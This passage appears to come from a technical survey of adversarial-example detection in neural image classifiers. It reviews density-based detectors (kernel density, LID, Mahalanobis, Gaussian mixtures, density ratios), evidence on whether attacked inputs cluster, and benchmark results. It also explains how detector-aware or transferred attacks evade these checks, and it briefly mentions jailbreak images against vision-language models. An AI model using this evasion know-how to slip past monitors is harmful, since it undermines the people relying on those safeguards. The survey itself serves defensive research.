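For a two-dimensional Gaussian, 99% of members have a squared distance below 9.21, so the detector flags the input. Almost all the distance comes from $x_1$, which still has a typical value for class $+1$.

Suppose instead that the representation keeps only the score. In class $-1$ the score has a mean of $-8$ and a variance of $2^2\times1^2+20^2\times0.1^2=8$, so its standard deviation is about 2.83. The attacked input's score of $-2$ is 2.1 standard deviations from the mean. This is within the 99% limit of 2.58 for a single Gaussian variable, so the detector accepts the input.

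The attack and the input are the same in both cases. The score is enough for classification, but a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$ partly cancel in it, and their disagreement cannot be recovered from the sum. So whether adversarial examples are separate from benign ones depends on what information the representation keeps. Training for accuracy alone does not push a network to keep the two features apart once it has combined them.

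Even with both features available, the detector only increases the size of the change an attacker needs to make. From $(2,\,0.2)$, the smallest move that changes the classifier's output has length 0.40, and the smallest that also gets past the detector has length 1.04. About one input in six from class $+1$ starts with $x_1$ below 1.03. For most of these, an attacker who knows the limit can get past the detector by changing $x_2$ alone.

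The example also shows that attacked inputs can be separate from benign ones without forming a single cluster. Inputs of class $-1$ that go through the mirror-image attack gather around $(-2,\,0.3)$, in the opposite corner from attacked inputs of the other class. A network could bring the two groups together by computing the product $x_1x_2$, which is positive for about 95% of benign inputs and negative for nearly all attacked ones. But it would have to learn to compute this product, which doesn't help it classify benign inputs here.

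Adversarial training deals with the same conflict in another way. By Theorem 2 of Ilyas and colleagues, a robustly fitted model learns the true means but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With $\lambda=10$, the variances in the example go from 1 and 0.01 to 1.19 and 0.137. The classifier's weights become 1.68 and 1.46, and it labels $(2,\,-0.3)$ correctly. It does so by giving the non-robust feature very little influence, whereas a detector leaves that influence in place and looks for the disagreement.

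### Classifiers trained only on adversarial inputs

If the argument is right, adversarial examples with the same wrong label should have something in common. Joe, Hwang and Shin (2019) tested this in *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection*, with an experiment much like the relabelling one but run independently at about the same time. They attacked an ordinary classifier and collected the adversarial inputs with the wrong labels it gave them. To avoid collecting the same features repeatedly, they trained a second network to recognise features already in the collection and made the attack evade that network too. After up to 30 rounds, they trained a new classifier on the collection alone.

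They used MNIST and five classes (coat, trouser, sandal, sneaker and bag) from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the momentum iterative method, a version of PGD that carries part of each step over to the next, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that causes an error.

| Attack used to build the training set | MNIST, benign images | MNIST, new adversarial images | Fashion-MNIST, benign images | Fashion-MNIST, new adversarial images |
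|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37% | 54% | 53% | 100% |
| PGD | 85% | 81% | 71% | 95% |
| Momentum iterative | 92% | 73% | 78% | 93% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98% | 96% | 78% | 100% |

The table shows the share of benign images that the new classifier labelled correctly, and the share of adversarial images to which it gave the same wrong label as the original classifier. Guessing would score about 10% on MNIST and 20% on the five clothing classes.

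Joe and colleagues concluded that ordinary data must be full of vulnerable features, because the classifier does well on benign images. It also does well on adversarial images it hasn't seen, so they inferred that those with the same wrong label must share some high-level features. They hypothesised that such images share a distribution in some latent space, a space of learned features rather than pixels.

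The second conclusion is reasonable for these attacks, but it doesn't imply that a detector could tell adversarial inputs from benign inputs. The new classifier had to distinguish adversarial "zeros" from adversarial "ones", but never from real zeros. Its 98% accuracy on benign digits means that it put nearly all the real zeros in the same class as the adversarial zeros. If anything, this is evidence that real and adversarial zeros overlap in the features the classifier learned.

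This result is also weaker evidence than the result of the deterministic version of the relabelling experiment, because it doesn't rule out leakage from robust features. The low FGSM scores on benign images are another sign that the amount of useful signal in the perturbations depends on the attack.

*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) labels each perturbation with its target class and shows that a linear classifier can sort the perturbations by themselves almost perfectly. In more realistic settings, sorting them was less accurate but still much easier than sorting the original images. The paper also proves that perturbations are linearly separable for a two-layer network with random initial weights. Such a network hasn't learned any features from data, so the regularity in this case must come from the way the gradient carries label information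 back to the input. Perturbations can therefore resemble each other without containing useful features. A detector has a harder task than this linear classifier because it receives only the sum of the image and the perturbation.

### The overlap in the t-SNE plots

Joe and colleagues (2020) trained a network to map each MNIST digit to a point in ten dimensions, with one fixed centre per class, by minimising the distance between each image's representation and the centre of its class. The classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. They then ran targeted PGD attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and plotted the resulting representations with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

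In the plot, the adversarial examples for each target form their own cluster, which overlaps the benign cluster of the target class. Joe and colleagues found this surprising because the adversarial examples came from many digits that don't look like the target. They saw similar overlaps for an ordinary classifier and for three existing detectors, and concluded that overlap is a fundamental limitation of detectors that use distance to a class centre.

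The attack explains much of this. Instead of the usual classification loss, it minimised

$$\|H(x+\delta)-\mu_t\|_2 ,$$

where $H$ is the network and $\mu_t$ is the centre of the target class. When an attack pulls thousands of points towards one centre and succeeds, the points will gather around that centre whether or not they share any features. Such closeness is easy to achieve in ordinary networks: *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that representation matching, the method behind the robustified images, can give two completely different-looking images nearly identical representations.

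So the plot is weak evidence about where adversarial examples gather when the attacker isn't aiming for a centre. It's still relevant to security, because an attacker who knows that the detector measures distance to a centre would aim for the centre. But the word "fundamental" is too strong, because the plots only support the claim that distance to a centre fails in these particular representations. In the worked illustration, a different representation of the same input was enough to expose the attack.

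The plotting method is a second reason for caution. t-SNE turns distances into probabilities that one point would pick another as its neighbour, and then arranges points on the page to match those probabilities as well as possible. For points $i$ and $j$ at distance $d_{ij}$, the probability is

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} .$$

Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the probabilities t-SNE computes from those distances, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no clusters. They measure clustering by the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance $a$ to its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the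 nearest other cluster: $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. If squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, the score is 0.5. Adding 96 to every squared distance makes them 97 and 100 and cuts the score to 0.015, but t-SNE can produce the same plot.

That extreme case can't arise in the first plot of Joe and colleagues. In the proof, the data can have almost as many dimensions as there are points, but the plotted data has thousands of points in ten dimensions, and these can't all be nearly the same distance apart. Milder exaggeration is still possible. Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE often draws distant outliers inside the main clusters, in both real and artificial data. An adversarial example far from every benign one could therefore appear in the middle of a benign cluster, so apparent overlap is no more trustworthy than apparent clusters. Measuring distances in the original space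 avoids both problems.

### Distances in the representation itself

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made such measurements on CIFAR-10 in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when training continues long after a network has stopped making errors on its training data. The final representations of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means spread out until the angles between them are all equal. For ten classes, this angle is about 96 degrees. A fully collapsed network is close to the score-only case in the illustration, since its final representation contains almost no information about an image except its class.

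After an untargeted PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, images of the same true class no longer formed a recognisable group. But when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by predicted class, each group's mean pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the clean images in that class. They call this cluster leaping. This result wasn't guaranteed, because the attack only pushed images away from the correct class, not towards any particular wrong one. Random noise of similar size barely disturbed the clusters.

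The match wasn't exact. The average representations of attacked images varied in length, and individual representations were more scattered than clean ones. A detector that used only direction would miss most of these attacks, but one that also used length and scatter might catch some. This is less promising than it sounds, because the measurements mostly concern training images. Clean test images don't collapse as tightly, so a detector has to tolerate more scatter in practice. The attack also wasn't designed to match the target's length, whereas the one that Joe and colleagues used would match both length and direction.

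Not every attack moves the representation that far. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) studied 48 small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. At the largest perturbation budget, a one-step FGSM attack reduced the undefended networks' accuracy by 86 percentage points but moved the average image by only 0.41 times the typical distance between two clean images. These distances were measured in a three-dimensional embedding that links each clean image to its attacked version. Those links may have pulled the pairs together, so the true displacement could be larger. A short move across the decision boundary would leave an image between two clusters, where a likelihood-based detector has a good chance of detecting it. Iterative attacks can move the image deeper into the wrong cluster.

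The separation between clean and attacked images also depends on the layer. Su and colleagues built a simple classifier at each layer that assigns an image to the nearest class mean. In the early layers, it still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, although the full network got almost none right. By their measures, clean and attacked images were also about equally clustered in those layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the gap between clean and attacked activations becomes visible in layers 3 to 8.

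This fits the idea of mismatched features, though the mismatch is spread over several layers. Early representations still contain evidence of the true class, but the last one indicates the wrong class. A density model of the last layer alone may therefore assign the input a likelihood fairly typical of a frog, while a joint model of several layers could detect that the early layers don't fit.

### Are clean and adversarial images two domains?

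More evidence comes from batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks. For each channel of activations, it subtracts the mean over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$, which are both learned numbers. Very different means and standard deviations for clean and adversarial images would suggest that they occupy different regions of the representation space.

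Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, adversarially trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet. When the training data contained equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the network classified 20.9% of test images correctly under a 2,000-step PGD attack. Leaving out the clean images raised this to 39.2%. When they restored the clean images but gave each kind of image its own batch-normalisation layers, accuracy under attack was 38.3%. With the layers for clean images switched in, the same network classified clean images about as well as an ordinary one.

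They explained this with a two-domain hypothesis, in which clean and adversarial images come from different distributions and one set of normalisation statistics can't serve both. As evidence, they plotted the means and variances of 20 random channels, which differed markedly between the two sets of layers. They also cited earlier work in which classifiers had learned to tell adversarial images from clean ones. That work isn't independent support for detection, since its use here depends on detection working.

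*Towards Defending Multiple $\ell_p$-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) extends the idea by proposing a separate domain for each type of perturbation, based on different statistics in separate normalisation layers. If that is right, a detector that learned one adversarial cluster from $\ell_\infty$ attacks might not recognise $\ell_2$ attacks. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) compares a network trained on clean images with one trained on adversarial images and again finds different statistics.

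Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, found a flaw in the original comparison. The two sets of layers had learned different $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so clean and adversarial images had gone through different calculations before anyone compared their statistics. On CIFAR-10, the gap almost disappeared when they passed both kinds of image through the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Passing the same clean images through the two different sets produced a large gap. The objection applies even more strongly to the 2022 comparison, whose two networks shared no weights.

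They also checked whether the statistics matter for robustness. With the adversarial $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the network got 51.3% of images right under PGD when it used statistics from adversarial images, and 51.8% when it used statistics recalculated from clean ones. They propose instead that a network trained on both kinds of image has two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and benefits from some separate parameters for each.

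Their last comparison is the most relevant to detectors. In a network trained only on clean images, they measured how far the statistics of adversarial images were from those of clean images, and did the same for images with random noise of the same maximum size, 16/255. The two distances were about equal, even though the network classified 86.6% of the noisy images correctly and none of the adversarial ones.

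These findings remove most of the support that batch-normalisation statistics gave to the two-domain hypothesis, but they don't refute the argument from mismatched features. Means and variances describe one channel at a time, but a mismatch is a relation between channels. In the two-feature illustration, suppose that an attacker shifts every input's $x_2$ by 0.4 towards the wrong class, which fools the classifier about half the time. Each feature's mean and variance over the whole dataset stay the same, but the correlation between the two features goes from $+0.8$ to $-0.8$. Batch-normalisation statistics would not show this change. A density model with a full covariance matrix could detect it, provided that both features are still in the representation.

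### Looking for a common direction

Recent studies have looked for a single direction in activation space along which attacks push many different images. Sharing a direction is a weaker condition than forming a cluster, because images can all move the same way and still end up in different places.

The clearest positive evidence comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Taking 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they averaged the difference between the attacked and clean activations at one layer, the sixth. They then kept only the part of this average that lies in directions where clean activations have little energy, and weighted each direction $j$ by

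$$a_j=\frac{v_j^\top\bar\Delta}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $v_j$ is the direction, $\bar\Delta$ is the average shift and $\sigma_j$ measures the strength of clean activations along $v_j$. Dividing by the square of the clean strength is close to what the Mahalanobis distance does. It also matches the Gaussian model, in which attacks gain the most along directions where the data vary least.

Wang and colleagues edited the model so that activity along the combined direction triggers a large response in an output direction they chose. In 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images from STL-10, a different dataset, the responses overlapped heavily before the edit and separated well after it. The signal must already have been in the unedited model, because the edit changes only the weights that come after the activations in question and, with their settings, adds eight times the component of the activation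 along the combined direction. The responses overlapped before the edit because they were measured along an output direction that had nothing to do with attacks. One direction and one threshold, both fixed in advance, then worked for all 16 of their datasets, so at least this attack seems to leave a trace that doesn't depend on the class.

*Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (2024) describes a similar approach for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its detector computes an "attacking direction" from pairs of benign and adversarial inputs, then flags inputs whose internal representations are similar to that direction.

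Directions like this are easy to misread. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmless images with jailbreak images, which are meant to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Both kinds moved the model's activations in much the same direction. In one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B the overlap was 0.949, where 1 is a perfect match, and it was at least 0.75 in all 15 combinations tested. The jailbreak images differed in that layer by moving the activations further. Most of the apparent "attack direction" there was the effect of adding an image.

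Comparing attacked inputs only with clean ones can't rule out this kind of mistake. The comparison also needs inputs with harmless changes of the same size, such as the random noise that Zhang and colleagues used. The STL-10 plot includes only clean and attacked images, so it doesn't show how much of the CLIP signal ordinary noise would produce.

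## How do detectors estimate density in a network that is already trained?

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early detector, compared adversarial copies of CIFAR-10 images with copies altered by random noise of about the same size. It estimated the density of each copy's representation in the network's last hidden layer. Depending on the attack, the adversarial copy had a lower density than the noisy one for 70% to 99% of the images. Low density in an ordinary network can therefore be a sign of an attack and not just of any small change, though for some attacks the sign is weak.

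These detectors leave the classifier unchanged. They differ in how they compute a score from a limited number of benign representations, and in whether they also need examples of attacks.

### Distances to individual training images

Feinman and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training representation and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new point. If $\phi(x)$ is the representation of $x$ in the last hidden layer and $X_t$ is the set of training images in the predicted class $t$, the estimate is, up to a constant factor,

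$$\hat K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width of the bumps. The estimate drops to almost nothing between training points if the bumps are too narrow, and blurs separate groups together if they are too wide. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, later settled on 0.26 for a CIFAR-10 network. With that bandwidth, a training image 0.26 away adds 0.37 to the sum and one 1 away adds less than a millionth, so only very close neighbours contribute much.

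This method doesn't assume that a class has any particular shape, and only the bandwidth has to be fitted. However, scoring one image requires computing its distance to every training image in the predicted class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the detector has to keep all their representations in memory.

Feinman and colleagues also tracked the density of a few MNIST digits during an attack. Density under the true class fell while density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. They expected attacks to move an image towards the wrong class without quite reaching it. Density alone would not detect an image that got very close to that class, so they added a second score. They ran the network 50 times with a random half of the units in some layers switched off (dropout) and measured how much the outputs varied. A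 logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, combines the two scores.

Ma and colleagues argued that density can miss an adversarial example even when its surroundings are unusual. They drew a benign and an adversarial point that each had 50 neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. Their alternative, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how fast neighbours accumulate as the search radius grows. If doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, the data are spread along something like a line, and the dimension is 1. If it multiplies the number by eight, they fill a volume, and the dimension is 3. With $F(r)$ as the share of the data within distance $r$ of $x$, the definition is

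$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

and the estimate from the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose $k=4$. Neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an LID estimate of 1.7, but neighbours at 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1 give about 23. We would expect the second pattern for a point off to one side of the data, which has no close neighbours but many at about the same distance. In the drawing by Ma and colleagues, the benign point had an LID of about 1.5 and the adversarial point about 4.4.

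Detectors use LID for the same purpose as a density estimate and compute it from the same data, but LID is not a density. Multiplying every distance by ten would greatly reduce the density but leave the LID unchanged.

To save time, Ma and colleagues compared each image with a batch of only 100 benign images, using the 20 nearest on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did this at every layer, which gave 26 scores for their CIFAR-10 network, and combined the scores by logistic regression. A random batch of 100 images from ten classes contains only about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest nearly always include images from other classes, which makes the score less local than its name suggests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from such small batches are unstable, but they found them good enough in practice, and batches of 1,000 improved detection further.

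### Gaussian clusters

The Gaussian fit of Lee and colleagues replaces thousands of stored points with one mean per class and one shared covariance matrix. To justify it, they start from the softmax formula, with which most networks turn their final representation $z$ into class probabilities. If each class is Gaussian and all classes share a covariance $\Sigma$, the probability of class $c$ has exactly that form:

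$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\!\big(\mu_{c'}^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\mu_{c'}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_{c'}+\log\pi_{c'}\big)},$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of inputs in class $c$. They suggest that a network trained with softmax might therefore have Gaussian representations.

This is only a weak argument, because many other distributions lead to the same formula. Multiplying every class's density by the same function of $z$ changes how common each representation is but not the class probabilities, because the function cancels. Training a classifier therefore doesn't determine that function, which a detector needs. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's softmax. That result is more reassuring, but it also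 tests how well the Gaussians separate the classes, not whether they give the right density far from the centres.

Their full detector uses many layers:

1. At the end of each block of layers, average each channel over the whole image, so that every channel contributes one number. Fit the class means and the shared covariance to these numbers.
2. For a new image $x$, find the nearest class mean $\hat c$ at layer $\ell$.
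3. Change the image slightly to bring it closer to that mean: $\hat x=x-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x d_{\ell,\hat c}(x)^2\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step and $d_{\ell,\hat c}$ is the Mahalanobis distance at layer $\ell$.
4. Pass $\hat x$ through the network and record $M_\ell=-\min_c d_{\ell,c}(\hat x)^2$.
5. Add up the layers with weights $\alpha_\ell$ to get the final score $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell$.

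Step 3 resembles an attack in reverse, and it helps if benign images move closer to a class mean more readily than abnormal ones do. Lee and colleagues measured its effect on a related task, in which a CIFAR-10 network had to reject photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. With 5% of CIFAR-10 images wrongly rejected, a detector using only the distance at the last layer caught 54.5% of the house numbers. Adding step 3 raised this to 92.3%, adding the other layers instead raised it to 91.5%, and adding both raised it to 96.4%. Step 3 requires a gradient computation and an additional pass through the network for every layer that the detector uses.

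Although this detector combines layers, it can't directly detect the mismatch between early and late layers described earlier, because step 2 chooses the nearest class separately at each layer. An image that looks like a typical dog in one layer and a typical frog in another gets a good score in both. Detecting the conflict would require using the same class at every layer or modelling the layers jointly. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which applies the Mahalanobis distance to language-model prompts, accounts for correlations between layers. It estimates the covariance with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards a simpler matrix so that it can be inverted reliably.

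A single Gaussian per class may also be too simple. A network might represent trucks seen from the front and trucks seen from the side as two separate groups, with few real trucks in between, and a single Gaussian would put its highest density in the gap. Zheng and Hong (2018), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties*, give each class its own mixture of $K$ Gaussians:

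$$p(z\mid c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ck}\,\mathcal N\big(z;\mu_{ck},\Sigma_{ck}\big).$$

I-defender fits a mixture of Gaussians to each class's activations with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each Gaussian produced each training point and refitting every Gaussian to the points weighted by those probabilities. I-defender rejects an image if the density of its activations under the predicted class's mixture is below that class's threshold. It models only the fully connected layers, because activations in convolutional layers depend on where things are in the picture and are harder to model.

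The added flexibility needs more data. A covariance matrix for a representation of 512 numbers has 131,328 separate entries. Lee and colleagues can estimate theirs from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but the $K$ Gaussians in a class mixture have to share the 5,000 images of that class.

### Density ratios

Estimating a density in many dimensions is hard, and comparing two samples doesn't require it. Gondara (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Density Ratio Estimates*, directly estimates the ratio

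$$r(x)=\frac{p_a(x)}{p_b(x)}$$

between a sample $a$ of images known to be benign and a sample $b$ of images under suspicion, using a least-squares fit. If both samples come from the same distribution, the ratio should be close to 1. Unlike the other detectors, this one uses raw pixels, separately for each colour channel, and so doesn't need access to the network at all. But it has to fit a new ratio for every batch it examines.

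With batches of 100 MNIST images and an FGSM budget of 0.3, the average ratio was 20.7 when the suspect images were adversarial and 1.3 when they were benign. At a budget of 0.1, the averages were 1.83 and 1.32. Gondara reports confidence intervals from 100 repetitions but no AUC. The interval widths imply that individual ratios had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5. If the ratios were roughly normally distributed, the AUC for classifying a whole batch at this budget would be about 0.8. On CIFAR-10, the smallest FGSM budget was also 0.1, about three times the usual budget.

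Gondara also tried the method on single suspect images at a budget of 0.3. The average ratio was 22.2 for an adversarial image and 6.5 for a benign one, so a threshold set on batches would produce false alarms on single images. This is the least convincing of the methods here for checking one input at a time.

### What detectors learn from examples of attacks

Most of these detectors fit their density only to benign data, but several then use adversarial examples to decide how to combine scores. Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if it needs adversarial examples at any stage, and by that definition three of the five are supervised:

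| Detector | What it takes from benign data | What it learns from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with dropout | Stored representations of each class | How to weight density against dropout uncertainty |
| LID | A batch of images to compare with | Weights of the layers, number of neighbours |
| Mahalanobis | Means and covariance at each layer | Weights of the layers, size of the step $\eta$ |
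| Class mixtures | Mixtures and thresholds | Nothing |
| Density ratio | A batch of images to compare with | Nothing |

Kernel density alone needs no adversarial examples if the defender chooses the bandwidth and threshold from benign data. The same is true of the Mahalanobis distance at a single layer. Logistic regression brings back the density ratio in another form, because the odds it estimates are proportional to the density of the scores under attack divided by their density on benign images. Its estimate therefore depends on which attacks the defender included in the training data.

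In most of the original tests, the attackers knew the classifier or a substitute for it but ignored the detector. Ma and colleagues also tried an attack designed to lower the LID score, which almost always failed, and Zheng and Hong tried one that used I-defender's rejection rule. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for attackers who ignored the detector. Feinman and colleagues trained and tested the combined detector on FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, JSMA (which changes only a few pixels) and two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start. The detector's overall AUC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN.

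Ma and colleagues retested kernel density by itself. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.65 for FGSM, 0.91 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.99 for a version of BIM that keeps iterating long after the prediction has changed. LID's AUCs on the same attacks were 0.82, 0.99 and 0.998. On MNIST, LID's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.998 for all five attacks.

Lee and colleagues compared three detectors on a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. One detector combined kernel density with the network's confidence rather than its uncertainty under dropout. They first trained each detector on the same attack they would test it on, then retrained it on FGSM alone. The DeepFool attack looks for the nearest decision boundary.

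| Detector | Trained on | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with confidence | Same attack | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| | FGSM only | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| LID | Same attack | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| | FGSM only | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis | Same attack | 0.996 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| | FGSM only | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The Mahalanobis detector has the highest AUC in every column, and it generalizes well to BIM and Carlini-Wagner. Its drop in AUC on DeepFool may depend on the network, since its AUC on a second architecture, DenseNet, was 0.83 with either kind of training.

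An AUC of 0.16 means the detector usually ranked BIM examples as less suspicious than benign images. The added confidence score probably caused this. In tests by Ma and colleagues, kernel density trained on FGSM still scored 0.90 on the long-running BIM, whereas dropout uncertainty trained the same way scored 0.03. They suggest that BIM moves examples so far past the decision boundary that the network's prediction becomes more stable than for a real photograph. A detector trained on FGSM to flag unstable predictions will then treat these examples as benign.

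Two details make the Mahalanobis figures less impressive than they look. First, the paper's introduction says the detector catches 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples while rejecting 5% of benign images, but the results table gives the same number as the AUC, which is a weaker claim. Second, the perturbations may have been large. The average $\ell_\infty$ change was 0.25 for FGSM and 0.26 for BIM. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these changes were about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. If Lee and colleagues first divided the images by their standard deviation, as is common, the changes were only about twice the limit.

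Zheng and Hong compared I-defender with a small network that others had trained to recognise one iterative $\ell_\infty$ attack from the classifier's activations. The trained network scored 98.2% on that attack, and I-defender scored 81.3%. But the trained network scored 49.3%, no better than guessing, on both DeepFool and a weaker version of the attack it was trained on. I-defender scored 87.6% on DeepFool and 78.7% on the weaker attack.

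Zheng and Hong label these figures as AUCs, but the figures vary with the detection threshold, and an AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. They are probably accuracies on equal numbers of benign and adversarial images. If so, I-defender caught about two thirds of the iterative attacks and 80% of the DeepFool attacks while rejecting 5% of benign images. Modelling only benign data gives more even results here, but they are well below the best supervised figures.

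I-defender did better on simpler images. When the attacker ran FGSM on a substitute network with a budget of 0.3, I-defender's AUC was 0.993 on MNIST and 0.985 on Fashion-MNIST. With a budget of 0.1, which makes the perturbations smaller and harder to detect, the AUC was 0.964 on MNIST and 0.930 on Fashion-MNIST.

### A comparison under the same conditions

Results from different papers are hard to compare. Ma and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for LID against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, but Lee and colleagues report 0.82 for the same method against the same kind of attack on a different network. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore tested eight detectors on the same networks and the same attacks, again with attackers who ignored the detector. The eight included LID and kernel density with dropout, but not the Mahalanobis detector or the class mixtures.

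They trained each of the two detectors on 70% of the test images and one attack at a time, then tested it on the same type of attack using the remaining images. They also attacked a second network, almost identical to the first, and tried the resulting images on the original. For CIFAR-10, the shares of successful attacks that the detectors caught include the following, with the false-positive rate in brackets:

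| Attack | Kernel density, direct | Kernel density, transferred | LID, direct | LID, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 35% (7%) | 50% | 53% (4%) | 49% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 92% (1%) | 2% | 94% (2%) | 3% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 55% (9%) | 11% | 78% (18%) | 13% |
| DeepFool | 54% (1%) | 84% | 64% (6%) | 88% |

The false-positive rates for transferred attacks are the same as for direct ones, because the detector is the same. Averaged over all the direct attacks on CIFAR-10, kernel density caught 46% of adversarial examples with 4% false positives, and LID caught 67% with 10% false positives. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average detection rates were 31% and 46%, and against several attacks the detectors flagged no inputs, benign or adversarial. A procedure that works on ten classes can therefore fail completely on 200 without retuning.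 The scores may still have contained some information in those cases, since a lower threshold might have caught some attacks.

For $\ell_\infty$ PGD, where the results are most striking, both detectors caught more than nine in ten of the direct attacks but flagged transferred ones hardly more often than benign images. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, had already found LID ineffective against examples made on another network, so an attacker who uses such examples can get past the detector without knowing that it exists.

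Aldahdooh and colleagues say kernel density fails because transferred examples have high density and low uncertainty. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer, since features shared by both networks would move the image towards real members of the wrong class. A direct PGD attack can also exploit peculiarities of the network it was made on, and may push the representation to extremes that are easy to detect. A detector trained on direct attacks would learn to recognise those extremes. DeepFool shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because its transferred examples tend to stay close to a decision boundary, where benign images are rare.

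Neural-network invariant checking (NIC) caught 79% of direct CIFAR-10 attacks on average, the highest rate of the eight detectors, and it learned only from benign data. It trains a one-class classifier, which learns the boundary of a single set of data, on the activations at each layer and on how they change from one layer to the next. It also rejected 10% of benign images, more than twice as many as kernel density did, so part of its lead may come from a looser threshold. Aldahdooh and colleagues didn't report its results on transferred attacks.

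Later attacks that took the detector into account got past both kernel density and LID. I-defender had already shown the same weakness in its original tests, where its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.59 when the attack used the detector's parameters. A more accurate density estimate can't help detect an image whose representation is typical of the wrong class, as in the score-only case of the two-feature illustration.

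## How can a network be trained to give adversarial examples their own cluster?

If an attacked image has a representation typical of the wrong class, a detector needs a different representation to catch it. Joe and colleagues train one by repeatedly attacking the current network and teaching it to place the resulting adversarial examples away from the benign ones. Their 2019 design uses a separate model for each class, and their 2020 design uses a single network and a set of fixed points.

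### Two latent spaces for each class

The 2019 design is based on the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from the code. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code, and the autoencoder samples the number from the Gaussian they define. Training also pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, so the density of that Gaussian at a code indicates how typical the code is.

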